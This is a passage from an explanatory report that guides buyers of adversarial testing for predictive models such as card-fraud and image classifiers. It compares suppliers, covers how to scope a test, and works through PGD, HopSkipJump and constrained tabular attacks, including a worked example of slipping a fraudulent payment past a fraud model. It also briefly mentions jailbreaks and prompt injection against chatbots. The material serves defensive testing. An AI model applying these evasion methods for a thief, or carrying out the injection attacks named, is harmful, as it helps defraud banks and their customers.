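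The clearest change is at Mindgard, a company that grew out of research at Lancaster University. In January 2025, Mindgard announced in *AI Red Teaming for Image Models* that its software could test any image classifier through the same interface as an ordinary user. The software offered two attacks, SquareAttack and BoundaryAttack. SquareAttack alters square patches of a picture and sends more than 300 variants to the model. BoundaryAttack starts with a heavily altered picture that the model gets wrong, then gradually reduces the alteration while keeping the answer wrong, which takes more than 3,000 variants.

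This was close to a repeatable, off-the-shelf test of a predictive model, but it had limits. In a demonstration on a classifier of handwritten digits, the software gave a risk score of 80 per cent for SquareAttack and 100 per cent for BoundaryAttack. The second score means little without the size of the final change to the image, because BoundaryAttack always ends with a wrong answer if it can find one to start from. Mindgard also supplied a fixed set of test images, including medical scans, faces and satellite pictures, so a factory that inspects welds would need its own images.

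As of December 2026, Mindgard's *AI Red Teaming Services* page covers chatbots, agents, the filters around them and the underlying models. It describes images, audio and documents as ways to carry hidden instructions to a generative model. The service still includes some predictive testing, because Mindgard tries to get past the filters, and a filter that classes messages as safe or harmful is a predictive model. But nothing on the page suggests that Mindgard tests banks' fraud models. In August 2026, Mindgard's *Offensive Security Testing for AI Systems* still advertised tests of image and audio models, so the image attacks may remain available on request.

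HiddenLayer still includes predictive models in its sales material. Its *Expert Services for the World’s Most Advanced AI Systems* offers attacks on "agentic, generative, and predictive AI applications". But the abilities listed for its automated product in *Simulate Attacks on Your AI* mostly concern prompts and agents. This fits the earlier point that hostile prompts are much easier to reuse from one client to the next than attacks on a fraud model.

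New investment is going mainly to agent security. HiddenLayer (2026) announced in September that it had raised $100 million, to spend largely on protecting agents while they run, including agents that write code. That brought its total funding to more than $155 million, according to SecurityWeek's *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*. A month earlier, Zenity (2026) had raised $125 million solely for agent security.

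Larger security companies have also been buying specialists. Cisco announced a deal for Robust Intelligence in 2024. In 2025 Palo Alto Networks announced one for Protect AI, Check Point one for Lakera, and F5 one for CalypsoAI. In November 2026 CrowdStrike agreed to buy Dreadnode, which makes software for attacking AI systems, and Fiddler, which monitors them. CrowdStrike did not disclose the prices, but *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report of $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler.

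Dreadnode's software can attack classifiers, as its staff described earlier in 2026. Otto's account of the purchase instead mentions jailbreaks, which bypass a chatbot's restrictions, and prompt injection, which puts hostile instructions into the text a model reads. Fiddler's technology will monitor agents. CrowdStrike could keep the classifier tests, but they were not the main reason for the purchase.

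Suppliers may be following demand, though some buyers want more than suppliers offer. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) drew on 15 interviews with government bodies and suppliers. Participants in a public-sector focus group complained that assurance firms concentrated on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, when the sector needed tests of a wider range of systems. The study is small and covers only defence, intelligence and policing, though organisations in those fields have strong reason to worry about attackers.

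### Thirteen suppliers compared

The dates in the table are for the suppliers' pages, not the work itself. "None found" means no public account of an attack on another organisation's predictive model.

| Supplier | Date | What it offers to test | Types of data | What the client receives | Published predictive work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenLayer | Aug 2026 | Predictive and generative models, agents | Not specified | Advice on fixes, scores before and after | Fraud models (2024) |
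| Advai | 2024 | Computer vision, text recognition, language models | Images, text | Stress tests, comparisons, monitoring | Face verification |
| Resaro | Undated | Face recognition | Images | Comparison of vendors | Face recognition, including presentation attacks |
| Trail of Bits | Dec 2026 | Models, pipelines, agents, hardware | Not specified | Findings, working attacks, test software, retest | Review of YOLOv7, attack unclear |
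| NCC Group | Undated | AI systems and their development | Not specified | Report with recommendations | None found |
| NetSPI | Oct 2025 | Mainly LLMs, custom work on other models | Mainly text | Security measurements, analysis of weaknesses | None found |
| KoreLogic | Aug 2026 | Mainly LLMs and agents, also evasion and extraction | Not specified | Findings, demonstrations, plan for fixes | None found |
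| Mindgard | Dec 2026 | Chatbots, agents, filters | Text, images, audio, documents | Replayable attacks, ranked findings, retest | Own demonstration on handwritten digits (2025) |
| Citadel AI | Undated | Vision, tabular and language models | Images, tables, text | Technical and governance reports | None found |
| LatticeFlow AI | Jan 2026 | AI governance, with earlier work on vision | Mainly images | Evaluation of data and models | US Army project, no attack described |
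| Adversa AI | Undated | Face recognition | Images | Not specified | None found |
| NavInfo | Undated | Computer vision, especially in cars | Images | Testing software | None found |
| Knogin | May 2026 | Any deployed model, according to Knogin | Not specified | Robustness score | None found |

The count of three probably underestimates how many firms can do the work. Banks rarely want to publicise weaknesses in their fraud models, and HiddenLayer does not name the client in its case study. Suppose a firm publishes one in 50 of its engagements and has tested ten predictive models. The chance that it has published none of the ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent.

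Suppliers' own figures also suggest that much of their work is private. HiddenLayer claims more than 100 engagements but doesn't say how many involved predictive models. Trail of Bits' four public engagements between March 2023 and September 2026 total 14 person-weeks, which is too little work to keep one consultant busy. Defence work is even less visible. Karner and colleagues found that secrecy makes it hard for police and defence bodies to describe their needs to the whole market, so some return to the same few vetted companies.

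The sample is also biased in the opposite direction, because all 13 suppliers advertise something relevant. The proportion of all security firms that could attack a fraud model is presumably much lower than three in 13.

Figures for the wider AI assurance market don't show how much anyone will spend on attacking predictive models. The UK government counted 524 firms supplying AI assurance, 84 of them specialists, but AI assurance includes legal advice, training and paperwork as well as technical tests. Forecasts of its growth also differ widely. The same research suggested that the UK market, worth £1.01 billion in 2024, could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, which implies growth of 18.5 per cent a year. Karner and colleagues cite a later government estimate of £18.8 billion, which implies 30 per cent a year, and a forecast of $276 billion for the world by 2030.

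Some of the most experienced testers work in-house and are not for hire. HiddenLayer argues that usually only giants such as Google, NVIDIA and Microsoft can afford their own AI red teams, though it has an interest in saying so because it sells outside testing. Smaller developers do test their own models. *Proteus* (Müller, TB and Ahmed, 2026) describes a system that Resemble AI built to search for combinations of ordinary audio processing that change its deepfake detector's verdict. In-house testers have an advantage over outside ones because they already understand the model and the data.

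The large firms' teams are also turning their attention to newer systems. Siva Kumar announced a Microsoft alliance with universities and outside researchers to strengthen frontier AI in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (2026). Siva Kumar was the first author of the 2020 interview study of 28 organisations described earlier.

### Questions to put to a supplier

A buyer can't rely on a certificate to identify a good supplier. Karner and colleagues found that UK government bodies struggled to judge the quality of assurance firms because of the lack of certification. A buyer can start by quickly checking whether the supplier works from a list of threats to predictive models. The OWASP AI Exchange, a non-profit security project, has such a list in its *AI security testing* guide, separate from the one for generative AI. A supplier that talks only about the OWASP Top 10 for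 LLM applications is probably offering a chatbot test.

More specific questions will show whether the supplier has thought about the client's model:

- *Which models like ours have you attacked?* A good answer names the type of model, the data, the attacker's goal and the result, including attacks that failed. If past clients insist on secrecy, the supplier should be able to offer a redacted report or a conversation with one of them. A research paper shows skill, but not experience with a client's deployed system.

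- *Who will do the work?* The supplier should name people who understand both machine learning and the kind of data involved. For a fraud model, they should also ask to speak to the bank's fraud investigators. The firm's total number of security testers is irrelevant if none of them has attacked a classifier.

- *How will you decide which changes are realistic?* The supplier should want to go through the inputs one by one and ask who controls each. Be wary of a supplier that proposes to change every input by the same percentage.

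- *Which attacks will you try, and why those?* A good answer includes crude tricks that criminals already use as well as mathematical attacks, and explains how the team will adapt if the first attempts fail. Running a standard collection of attacks with its default settings is a reasonable start, but the client's own engineers could do that.

- *Whose data will you use?* It should normally be recent data from the client, with an agreement on where the supplier will keep it. Public pictures of faces may tell an airport little about its own cameras.

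- *What could you not find out with the access we are offering?* An honest supplier will name something. If it promises the same confidence with a few hundred queries as with a full copy of the model, it either hasn't understood the question or doesn't want to lose the sale.

- *What will you report if every attack fails?* The report should list what the team tried, for how long and with how many queries. It should not declare the model secure.

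- *Do you also sell the fix?* This need not rule a supplier out, but the buyer should ask for at least one remedy that does not involve the supplier's own product. For the bank, that might be a delay on large payments.

- *Will you still offer this service when we need a retest?* Mindgard and Trail of Bits both advertise retests. With so many specialists changing owners or direction, the buyer should get the retest into the contract and keep working copies of the attacks.

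If two suppliers give equally good answers, the bank could run a small paid trial to choose between them. It could use a retired version of its fraud model with a weakness its investigators already know about, and give each supplier the same 200 blocked payments and the same number of queries. Finding the weakness would show that a supplier can do at least part of the job, but getting payments through by making the accounts ten years older would not.

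## Agreeing the attacker, the access and the limits of the test

Once a bank has chosen a supplier, the two sides write a scope. It sets out who the imagined attacker is, what the testers may use and what counts as a successful attack. Firms that break into computer networks for a living have worked this way for decades, but the habit is less established in AI. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teaming, none of which reported a pre-engagement stage, when a team and its client would agree terms. (Some teams may have agreed terms without writing about it.)

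The result of a test can depend entirely on these terms. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) examines defences meant to stop rivals from copying a language model through its answers. One defence looked strong under one set of assumptions but failed once the attacker could add a one-token prefix (a token is a word or part of a word).

### Writing the scope field by field

The attacker's goal should be something a real person would want. "Cause errors" is too vague, because a tester could meet that goal by making a fraud model block honest payments, which might suit a saboteur but would earn a thief nothing.

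The next step is to list the model's inputs and note who controls each. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the inputs of a card-fraud model into those the thief controls, such as the amount, those the thief knows but can't change, such as the card number, and those the thief doesn't know. The last group is large because banks calculate many inputs from past payments on a card or at a shop's terminal. Some earlier studies assumed that the thief had put malware on the victim's device to read this history, which is possible but much harder than buying a stolen card number.

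Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, made a similar list at Sony for a public dataset of loan applications with 20 fields. They treated four fields, including age and credit history, as ones the applicant could not change, and assumed that a human reviewer would check ten. In a paid engagement, the client's staff should replace such assumptions with facts.

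The scope also needs to cover what the attacker knows, including what the model returns after each attempt. Pearce and Severi, in *Zen and the Art of Adversarial Machine Learning*, note that the HopSkipJump attack needs only the model's label, while Square Attack needs its scores. If the bank gives testers the scores but shows customers only "approved" or "declined", the testers can use attacks that a thief couldn't use.

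A limit on attempts is harder to set than it looks, because a declined payment costs a thief more than an approved one. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, express the attacker's cost as

cost = *Qc* + *Fb*,

where *Q* is the total number of queries, *c* the basic cost of each, *F* the number that the system flags as bad, and *b* the extra cost of being flagged. They tried five attacks that see only labels on an image classifier. The attacks typically needed between 328 and 9,731 queries per picture, and at least half of the queries were of the kind a security system would flag.

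Debenedetti and colleagues designed attacks that get flagged less often, but *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. According to *Rewriting the Budget* (2025), the stealthier attacks can also need millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and the unflagged queries are not free either. A client should therefore ask testers to record total and flagged queries separately, even if the scope limits only the total.

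The definition of success can change the headline result several times over. Cartella and colleagues submitted 44 altered fraudulent transactions to a real production system. The model gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the original, which is 80 per cent, but the system automatically accepted only 6, or 14 per cent. A thief cares about the second figure. (With so few transactions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 27 per cent.)

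Finally, the scope should list which of the systems around the model the test includes. Software that prepares the inputs can undo an attack. Saving an altered picture as a JPEG, for example, may remove the alteration. A rules engine, which applies conditions written by hand, can block payments that the model would allow. If 40 per cent of altered payments get past the model and the rules stop three quarters of those, only 10 per cent get through.

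Including the surrounding parts in the test can also reveal a weakness that testing only the main model would miss. Gmail uses a small model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* reports that changing 13 bytes of a file fooled Magika 90 per cent of the time. An attacker could therefore get a malicious file sent to a scanner designed for another file type, without having to fool the specialised one.

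It is less clear whether an attack must also get past human reviewers. In card fraud, investigators see only a few of the most suspicious payments, so Lunghi and colleagues argue that a thief need only beat the automatic checks. Cartella and colleagues instead tried to avoid changing fields that reviewers look at. The client can settle this by checking what share of payments its staff review and what they see when reviewing them.

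### What outsiders can reach in practice

The best evidence on attackers' access comes from *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023). Between April and July 2023, the researchers asked 271 people who work with AI what a third party could access in their systems. The most common answer, at 33 per cent, was that outsiders could submit inputs and see the outputs, but could not access the model or its training data. Another 25 per cent gave outsiders no access to anything, and 7 per cent let them submit inputs without seeing the outputs. A quarter of respondents left at least one of these questions blank.

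Forty-nine per cent of respondents said that outputs were freely available, 8 per cent said that the model was, and 7 per cent said that the training data was. Only 4 per cent of cases met the conditions for a white-box evasion attack, compared with 35 per cent for a black-box one.

Researchers often assume more access than this. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues considered, the attacker could alter between 10 and 30 per cent of the training data, and in the other three the attacker could alter more. The table compares the number of queries that respondents allowed with the number that published black-box evasion attacks needed.

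| Queries allowed or needed | Share of respondents | Number of attack papers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | – |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Most of the attacks fall in the range of query limits that respondents reported least often, apart from the very highest limits. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers assume impractical numbers of queries and should aim for fewer than 100. But an attack that needs 500 queries also works on a system with no limit, so the mismatch is smaller than it appears. Adding up the rows shows that such an attack would fit within the limits of 24 to 29 per cent of respondents' systems.

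These figures are a weak guide for a bank. Only 13 respondents, about 5 per cent, worked in finance or insurance. The survey also grouped a company's clients with its employees rather than with third parties, so it may understate what an attacker could do by signing up as a customer. Respondents could also report only the access they knew about. Neither company size nor knowledge of AI security predicted how much access outsiders had, so a tester shouldn't assume that a client has restricted access to its model because it is large or knows about AI security.

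The survey is more than three years old, and most later work addresses different questions. *SoK* (2024), a study of AI security in health care, asked 106 US health-care professionals how realistic they found various threats. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) proposes a way to classify AI security incidents. Kakkad and colleagues compared the views of industry and academia on attacks against machine learning. None of these replaces the 2023 figures on access.

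### White-box, black-box or both

Few outsiders can see a model's weights, but a client may still want to show them to a tester, mainly to save time. A tester who has the weights can calculate which changes to an input matter instead of guessing, and so should find more weaknesses per day of paid work.

The payment-card industry reached a similar view about ordinary security tests. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015) stated that informed tests give more accurate results, and that black-box tests "offer very little in the way of value" for its purposes. Later wording, reproduced in Drummond's *PCI Pen Test Checklist* (2021), warns only that black-box tests may take more time, money and resources. This advice concerns networks and applications, but the argument about wasted time applies to models too.

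White-box access is also sometimes realistic. Google had published Magika, and the version in Gmail had the same weights, so anyone could prepare an attack on their own computer. For card-fraud models, Lunghi and colleagues assume that thieves may learn how the system works in general, but not its weights, which change over time. A grey-box test matches those assumptions most closely.

The case for black-box testing is that it shows what an outsider could achieve and whether anyone at the client notices. Its findings are also hard to dismiss, because nobody can object that a real attacker wouldn't have had the model's weights. And the client doesn't have to hand over a valuable model.

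A failed attack may show only that the tester ran out of time. Suppose that each attempt has an independent 1 in 500 chance of finding a way through. A tester who makes 500 attempts will find nothing 37 per cent of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰), while an attacker who makes 2,000 will fail only 2 per cent of the time. The client could therefore receive a clean report on a model that such an attacker would almost certainly beat.

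If the budget allows, the client should buy both a black-box and a white-box test, starting with the black-box test. Testers who have studied the weights can't forget them, so the reverse order requires a second team. The white-box phase then shows whether the black-box testers missed anything. A weakness that appears only in the white-box phase is less urgent, but the client should fix it if the model might leak or if a more persistent attacker could find it.

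Clients can also wait to help testers until they get stuck. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which covers attack tests on the live systems of major financial firms, allows "leg-ups", which are information or access that the client gives to testers who can't otherwise continue. This stops one obstacle from using up the whole engagement. The test report should list every leg-up, because a real attacker would not have had that help.

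### Data, vendors, live systems and the law

A client may be unable to give testers access that would improve the test. A bank's training data contains its customers' payments, for example, and privacy law or the bank's own policies may prevent it from sending them to a supplier. Testers can often work on the bank's premises instead, or use records stripped of names. Made-up records are safer still, but they may not resemble real ones, and they are useless for a membership inference test, which needs records of people who were in the training data.

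The model itself may be confidential too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) discusses this problem for the most advanced general-purpose models. Its suggestions include structured access, in which outsiders work with a model through a controlled interface without receiving a copy. This would also suit a fraud model if the interface lets testers run the calculations they need.

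Many clients don't own the model they want to test. If a bank buys fraud scores from a vendor, it can't hand over the weights, and its contract may forbid reverse engineering, which would rule out model extraction. An interviewee in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that firms can't assure their own clients that their AI is secure, because they have no assurance about their vendors.

The bank can ask the vendor to join the test or to share the report of an earlier one. Using an earlier report is cheaper, but the bank's own threshold, rules and customers may make its system easier or harder to fool than the one the vendor tested. If the test finds a flaw in the vendor's product, the vendor's other customers are probably exposed too, so the parties should agree beforehand who will tell them.

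If the model is hosted in the cloud, the hosting provider may also need to give permission. The PCI Security Standards Council has listed testing within third-party infrastructure among the ten main challenges of scoping a cloud test. According to a copy of the requirement on myctrl.tools, card-industry rules require shared hosting providers to support their customers' external penetration tests, for instance by supplying evidence of earlier tests. A bank can't use that evidence to judge whether a thief can fool its fraud model. The client should check the provider's terms for limits on security testing and automated traffic, and get written consent if the terms are unclear.

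Testing on a live system is the most realistic option and the riskiest. The European Commission's regulation warns of crashes, interrupted services, and lost or disclosed data. A live fraud test can also block honest customers' cards, send real money to the wrong place, and add hundreds of strange payments to the records the bank will use to train its next model. It is usually better to run most of the test on an isolated copy and then confirm a few findings on the live system. The researchers who attacked Gmail got its permission in advance and sent malware only to themselves.

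Testers need permission because breaking into a computer system without it is a crime in many countries. A client can authorise attacks only on systems it controls, and a card payment also passes through systems at a shop, the shop's bank and a card network, which the client may not control. The written authorisation should therefore name the systems, dates and testers, and include a telephone number for someone who can stop the test. The European Commission's regulation also requires outside testers to have professional indemnity insurance and to securely delete the data they collected. These requirements apply only to tests covered by the regulation, but other clients can write them into a contract.

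### A scope for a card-fraud model

The table fills in a scope for an invented bank. The thief has stolen card details but no contacts inside the bank.

| Field | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| Goal | Buy goods that the thief can resell |
| Can change | Amount, merchant and timing |
| Limits on changes | At least half the original amount, only merchants that sell resaleable goods, within 72 hours |
| Cannot change | Age of the account, past payments, cardholder's home country |
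| Knows | How fraud models generally work, but not this model's weights or the card's history |
| Sees | "Approved" or "declined" |
| Attempts | 500 in total, shared among 50 fraudulent payments that the bank currently blocks |
| Success | The bank approves a fraudulent payment without human review |
| Included | Input processing, model, threshold and rules engine |
| Excluded | Bank staff, passwords, merchants' systems and the card network |
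| Where | An isolated copy of the bank's system |

The limits on changes rule out successes that would be useless to a real attacker. Without them, a tester could succeed by cutting a £500 payment to £1 or redirecting it to a charity.

Timing is easy to get wrong. In the earlier three-input model, the thief's £500 payment scored 3.3, partly because the account had already made three payments that day. If the thief waits until the next day, that count falls to zero and the score becomes 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 0 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, which is below the blocking threshold of 2. The testers will discover this only if the bank's copy recalculates the count when the time changes. The 72-hour limit is based on a guess about how soon the cardholder will report the theft, so the bank's investigators should check that guess against past cases.

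The budget of 500 attempts gives the testers an average of ten for each payment. This thief has only three things to change, whereas the image attacks described above alter thousands of pixels and would need far more attempts. The testers may divide the attempts unevenly, for example by using many on the first few payments to learn what the bank allows.

To see whether 500 attempts is realistic, suppose that stolen cards cost £10 each and the bank blocks a card after three declined payments. If half of the attempts fail, the thief uses up 84 cards, which cost £840. Three successful purchases at £300 each would cover that. Lunghi and colleagues point out that every trial is a real transaction, so the thief can make money while still experimenting. A small-time criminal could therefore afford 500 attempts, and an organised gang could afford several times as many.

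The bank could add a second phase in which the same testers receive the weights and spend five more days on the same 50 payments. The limits on what the testers may change should stay the same. Otherwise, if they get more payments through, the bank won't know whether the weights or the looser limits made the difference.

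## Running a published attack on a client's model

After agreeing a scope with the client, testers choose an attack and try to make it work on the client's model. They usually start with projected gradient descent if they can see the model's weights. If they see only "approved" or "declined", they need an attack that works from labels alone, such as HopSkipJump. Researchers developed both attacks mainly on images, so testers have to change them considerably before using them on card payments or program files.

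### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) became popular after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark for defences. The attack repeats one small change many times:

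*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π[*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))]

Here *L* is the loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets further from the correct answer, and ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to each input. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every input moves by the same amount, the step size α. If an input has moved further from its original value than the allowed distance ε, the projection Π moves it back to the limit.

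The attack is easy to follow on the three-input fraud model from earlier, because its slopes never change. The thief's £500 payment scores 3.3, and the bank blocks anything that scores 2 or more. With ε = 1 and α = 0.25, each step lowers the score by 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.6 + 0.5) = 0.375. The score falls to 2.925, 2.55, 2.175 and then 1.8, so the payment goes through. A fifth step would cut the payment from £400 to £375, but the projection would return it to £400.

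The allowed distance describes the attacker, so the client should help set it. The step size and the number of steps describe only the search, and a bad choice can hide a weakness. If the tester had stopped after three steps, the score would have been 2.175 and the tester would have reported no weakness to the bank, even though the threat model let the attacker go further. On CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2 brightness levels with a limit of 8, which is enough to reach the limit and then change direction.

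A neural network's slope varies, so the search can get stuck. Testers therefore take more steps or start again from random points within the limit. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks, and it classified 87.3 per cent of unaltered CIFAR10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent after a single large step, 50.0 per cent after seven small ones and 45.8 per cent after twenty. For a network that read handwritten digits, accuracy was 93.2 per cent with 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3 per cent with 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, which took 50 times the computation. These networks are long out of date, but a client who receives a robust accuracy figure should still ask how many steps and restarts the testers used.

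### HopSkipJump

A tester who sees only labels can't compute a slope. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced one way around this, the Boundary Attack described earlier, which starts with a large change and gradually shrinks it. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) introduced a way to do this with far fewer queries.

HopSkipJump begins with any input that the model gets wrong, such as the original photograph mixed with heavy noise. The label changes somewhere between this input and the original, and a binary search finds that boundary by repeatedly trying the halfway point. Suppose a thief knows that the bank approves £100 from an account and blocks £500. The thief tries £300 (blocked), £200 (blocked), £150 (approved) and £175 (blocked). After these four queries, the thief knows the limit lies between £150 and £175.

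At the boundary, the tester tries many tiny random changes and records +1 for each one that the model gets wrong and −1 for each one that it gets right. Averaging these results gives an estimate of the slope:

direction ≈ (1/*B*) Σ φ(*x* + δ*u*ᵢ) *u*ᵢ

where the *u*ᵢ are *B* random directions, δ is the size of the changes and φ is the recorded +1 or −1. The tester moves in the estimated direction, deeper into the region where the model is wrong, and then runs a new binary search back towards the original. This usually meets the boundary at a closer point, and the process starts again.

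Estimating the direction takes most of the queries. HopSkipJump uses 100√*t* random changes in round *t*, so the first five rounds need 838 queries for this step. With the binary searches included, 1,000 queries are enough for about five rounds on a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels.

Chen and colleagues attacked 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The table shows their results as the largest change to any pixel in the median photograph, converted to brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255.

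| Queries per photograph | HopSkipJump | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15 levels | 67 levels |
| 5,000 | 4 levels | 60 levels |
| 20,000 | 2 levels | 8 levels |

A query count means little unless the allowed distance is stated with it. With an allowed distance of 8 levels, HopSkipJump typically needs 1,000 to 5,000 queries to succeed, while about 1,000 are enough at 16 levels.

The number of queries needed also depends on the attacker's goal. On small photographs, 1,000 queries were usually enough to find a slight change that produced any wrong label, but producing one particular wrong label took 2,000 to 5,000. A face-recognition client should expect a similar gap between the queries needed to avoid being recognised and those needed to pass as a specific customer.

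These counts date from 2019. Newer methods often need fewer than 1,000 queries, but that is still about 100 times the ten attempts per payment in the bank's scope.

### What goes wrong on a client's model

A tester looking for a published attack on a fraud model has few to choose from. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 63 per cent tested on images, and only 5 per cent covered malware, phishing or network intrusion. Just over half released their code, and 20 per cent included experiments on a real system. One team that attacked speech recognition reported that it could not directly use any existing gradient-based white-box method, even after estimating the gradients.

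Released code is usually written for the dataset in its paper, so the tester has to write new software to load the client's records, call the client's model and check the results. Dheekonda and colleagues, who sell a product meant to shorten this work, say testers can spend weeks assembling such workflows.

The attack may not suit the client's model. In Apruzzese and colleagues' review, 89 per cent of papers considered only neural networks, but many fraud models are collections of decision trees, built with software such as XGBoost. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the payment exceeds £400. Changing a payment from £500 to £499 doesn't alter the answer, so the slope is zero and PGD has no direction in which to change the payment. It leaves the payment as it was, every attack is logged as a failure, and a careless tester could present this as perfect robustness.

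Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) avoid this mistake in *FraudBench* by judging tree models mainly on black-box attacks. They tried Square Attack, which uses the model's scores, on an XGBoost model of online card payments. Under attack, the model ranked fraud above honest payments about as well as random guessing would. However, only 3 per cent of the altered records were possible payments, and the attack took 21 times as long as on a neural network. HopSkipJump needed so much computation on XGBoost that they ran it only in part.

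Preprocessing can erase an attack before it reaches the model. If a system rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16, a pixel at 100 becomes 96, and so does a pixel that the attacker has raised to 103. Shrinking a picture has a similar effect. If a system shrinks a 12-megapixel photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, each pixel the model receives may be the average of about 239 original ones. Independent random changes to those pixels then mostly cancel out, leaving about one fifteenth of their original strength.

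A tester can respond by attacking the whole chain, including the preprocessing in the calculation. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) recommends this and warns that attackers can get past most defences that rely on such filters. If a filter defeats an attack on the first day, the tester should adapt the attack before concluding that the filter works.

Hidden scores and query limits rule out other methods. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so an attack using their maximum of 25,000 queries would take 14 minutes. But with the card costs assumed earlier, a card thief making 1,000 queries, half of them declined, would use up 167 stolen cards, at a cost of £1,670, to get one £500 payment through. The bank might also notice a long run of nearly identical payments.

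Finally, the allowed distance may be meaningless for the client's data. Zeng and colleagues let each numerical input change by up to 0.1 standard deviations (a measure of how widely values spread). Suppose a bank's payment amounts have a standard deviation of £200 and its account ages have a standard deviation of four years. The attack could then change an amount by up to £20 and an age by up to about five months. A thief could change the amount by much more but couldn't change the age at all. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is a stress test that ignores an attacker's costs. In a paid test, it would be better to give each change a cost in pounds, or simply to list the changes a thief could make.

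### Tables of data

*Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 53 studies and describes three kinds of feasibility constraint. Some fields can't change, such as a date of birth. Others can take only certain values. For example, an account can't have made 2.75 payments today, although the first step of the PGD attack above produced that number. Fields can also depend on one another, as when a customer's total debt must equal the mortgage plus the card debt.

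Categories are especially hard to handle. Engineers often store a card's type as a list of 0s with a single 1, such as (1, 0) for Visa and (0, 1) for Mastercard. PGD can change this to (0.6, 0.4), a mix of Visa and Mastercard that no real card can have.

A record can satisfy every rule and still not be a useful attack. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of changing a loan applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed". This alters only one field, so it counts as a small change by one common measure of distance, but it makes the applicant a worse risk, and the lender would be right to refuse the loan.

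A tester can run an ordinary attack and discard the impossible records afterwards, or build the data's constraints into every step of the attack. Zeng and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same neural networks. In their loan data, the monthly instalment has to match the amount, interest rate and term. A $10,000 loan at 1 per cent a month for 36 months has an instalment of $332. If the attack reduces the loan to $9,000, the instalment has to fall to $299. An ordinary attack changes the two figures separately, so they nearly always stop matching. The constrained version recalculates the instalment after every step.

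The table shows the average number of possible records on which the attack changed the model's decision.

| How the attack treats constraints | Loans | Online card payments |
|---|---|---|
| Discards impossible records at the end | 3.7 | 0 |
| Repairs the record after every step | 2,071.0 | 93.7 |
| Repairs it and changes only fields the attacker controls | 2,832.3 | 4.3 |

The ordinary attack mostly failed because it rarely produced valid loan applications. A lender that relied on the first row would wrongly conclude that its model was almost impossible to fool.

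Restricting the attacker to certain fields raised the count for loans because the attack no longer touched fields where a change could make a record invalid. Before the restriction, 73 per cent of the changed decisions involved valid records, which implies about 2,829 changed decisions in total. The restriction left that total almost the same but made every record valid.

For card payments, the restriction removed nearly all of the successes, because the model relied mostly on information that a thief can't alter. The test data contained roughly 410 fraudulent payments, so 4.3 changed decisions amount to at most about 1 per cent of them. Some of those changes may be honest payments that the model began to block, because the counts include changes in both directions. This is encouraging for banks, but the result comes from one public dataset, and each change was kept small. Another bank's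 model may rely more on the amount or the merchant.

Whether an attack respects the data's constraints can even change which model looks most robust. Under an unconstrained Square Attack on the card payments, the neural network held up best of three models and XGBoost worst. When Zeng and colleagues discarded the impossible records, the order reversed. A bank that chose between suppliers on the unconstrained result could buy the wrong model.

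### How well constrained attacks work

Until recently, testers had few good tools. In *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran two earlier gradient attacks on 20 combinations of dataset and neural network. One fooled the models on 3 records and the other on 132. Their own method, constrained adaptive PGD (CAPGD), succeeded on all of those records and 6,597 more. A tester with only the older attacks would have reported that most of the models were robust.

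CAPGD makes several changes to PGD. It subtracts a penalty for each broken rule from the loss,

total = loss − sum of penalties,

so that the search is drawn towards records that are both possible and misclassified. After each step, it recalculates any field that other fields determine. It also halves the step size when progress stalls, and starts once from the original record and once from a random point nearby.

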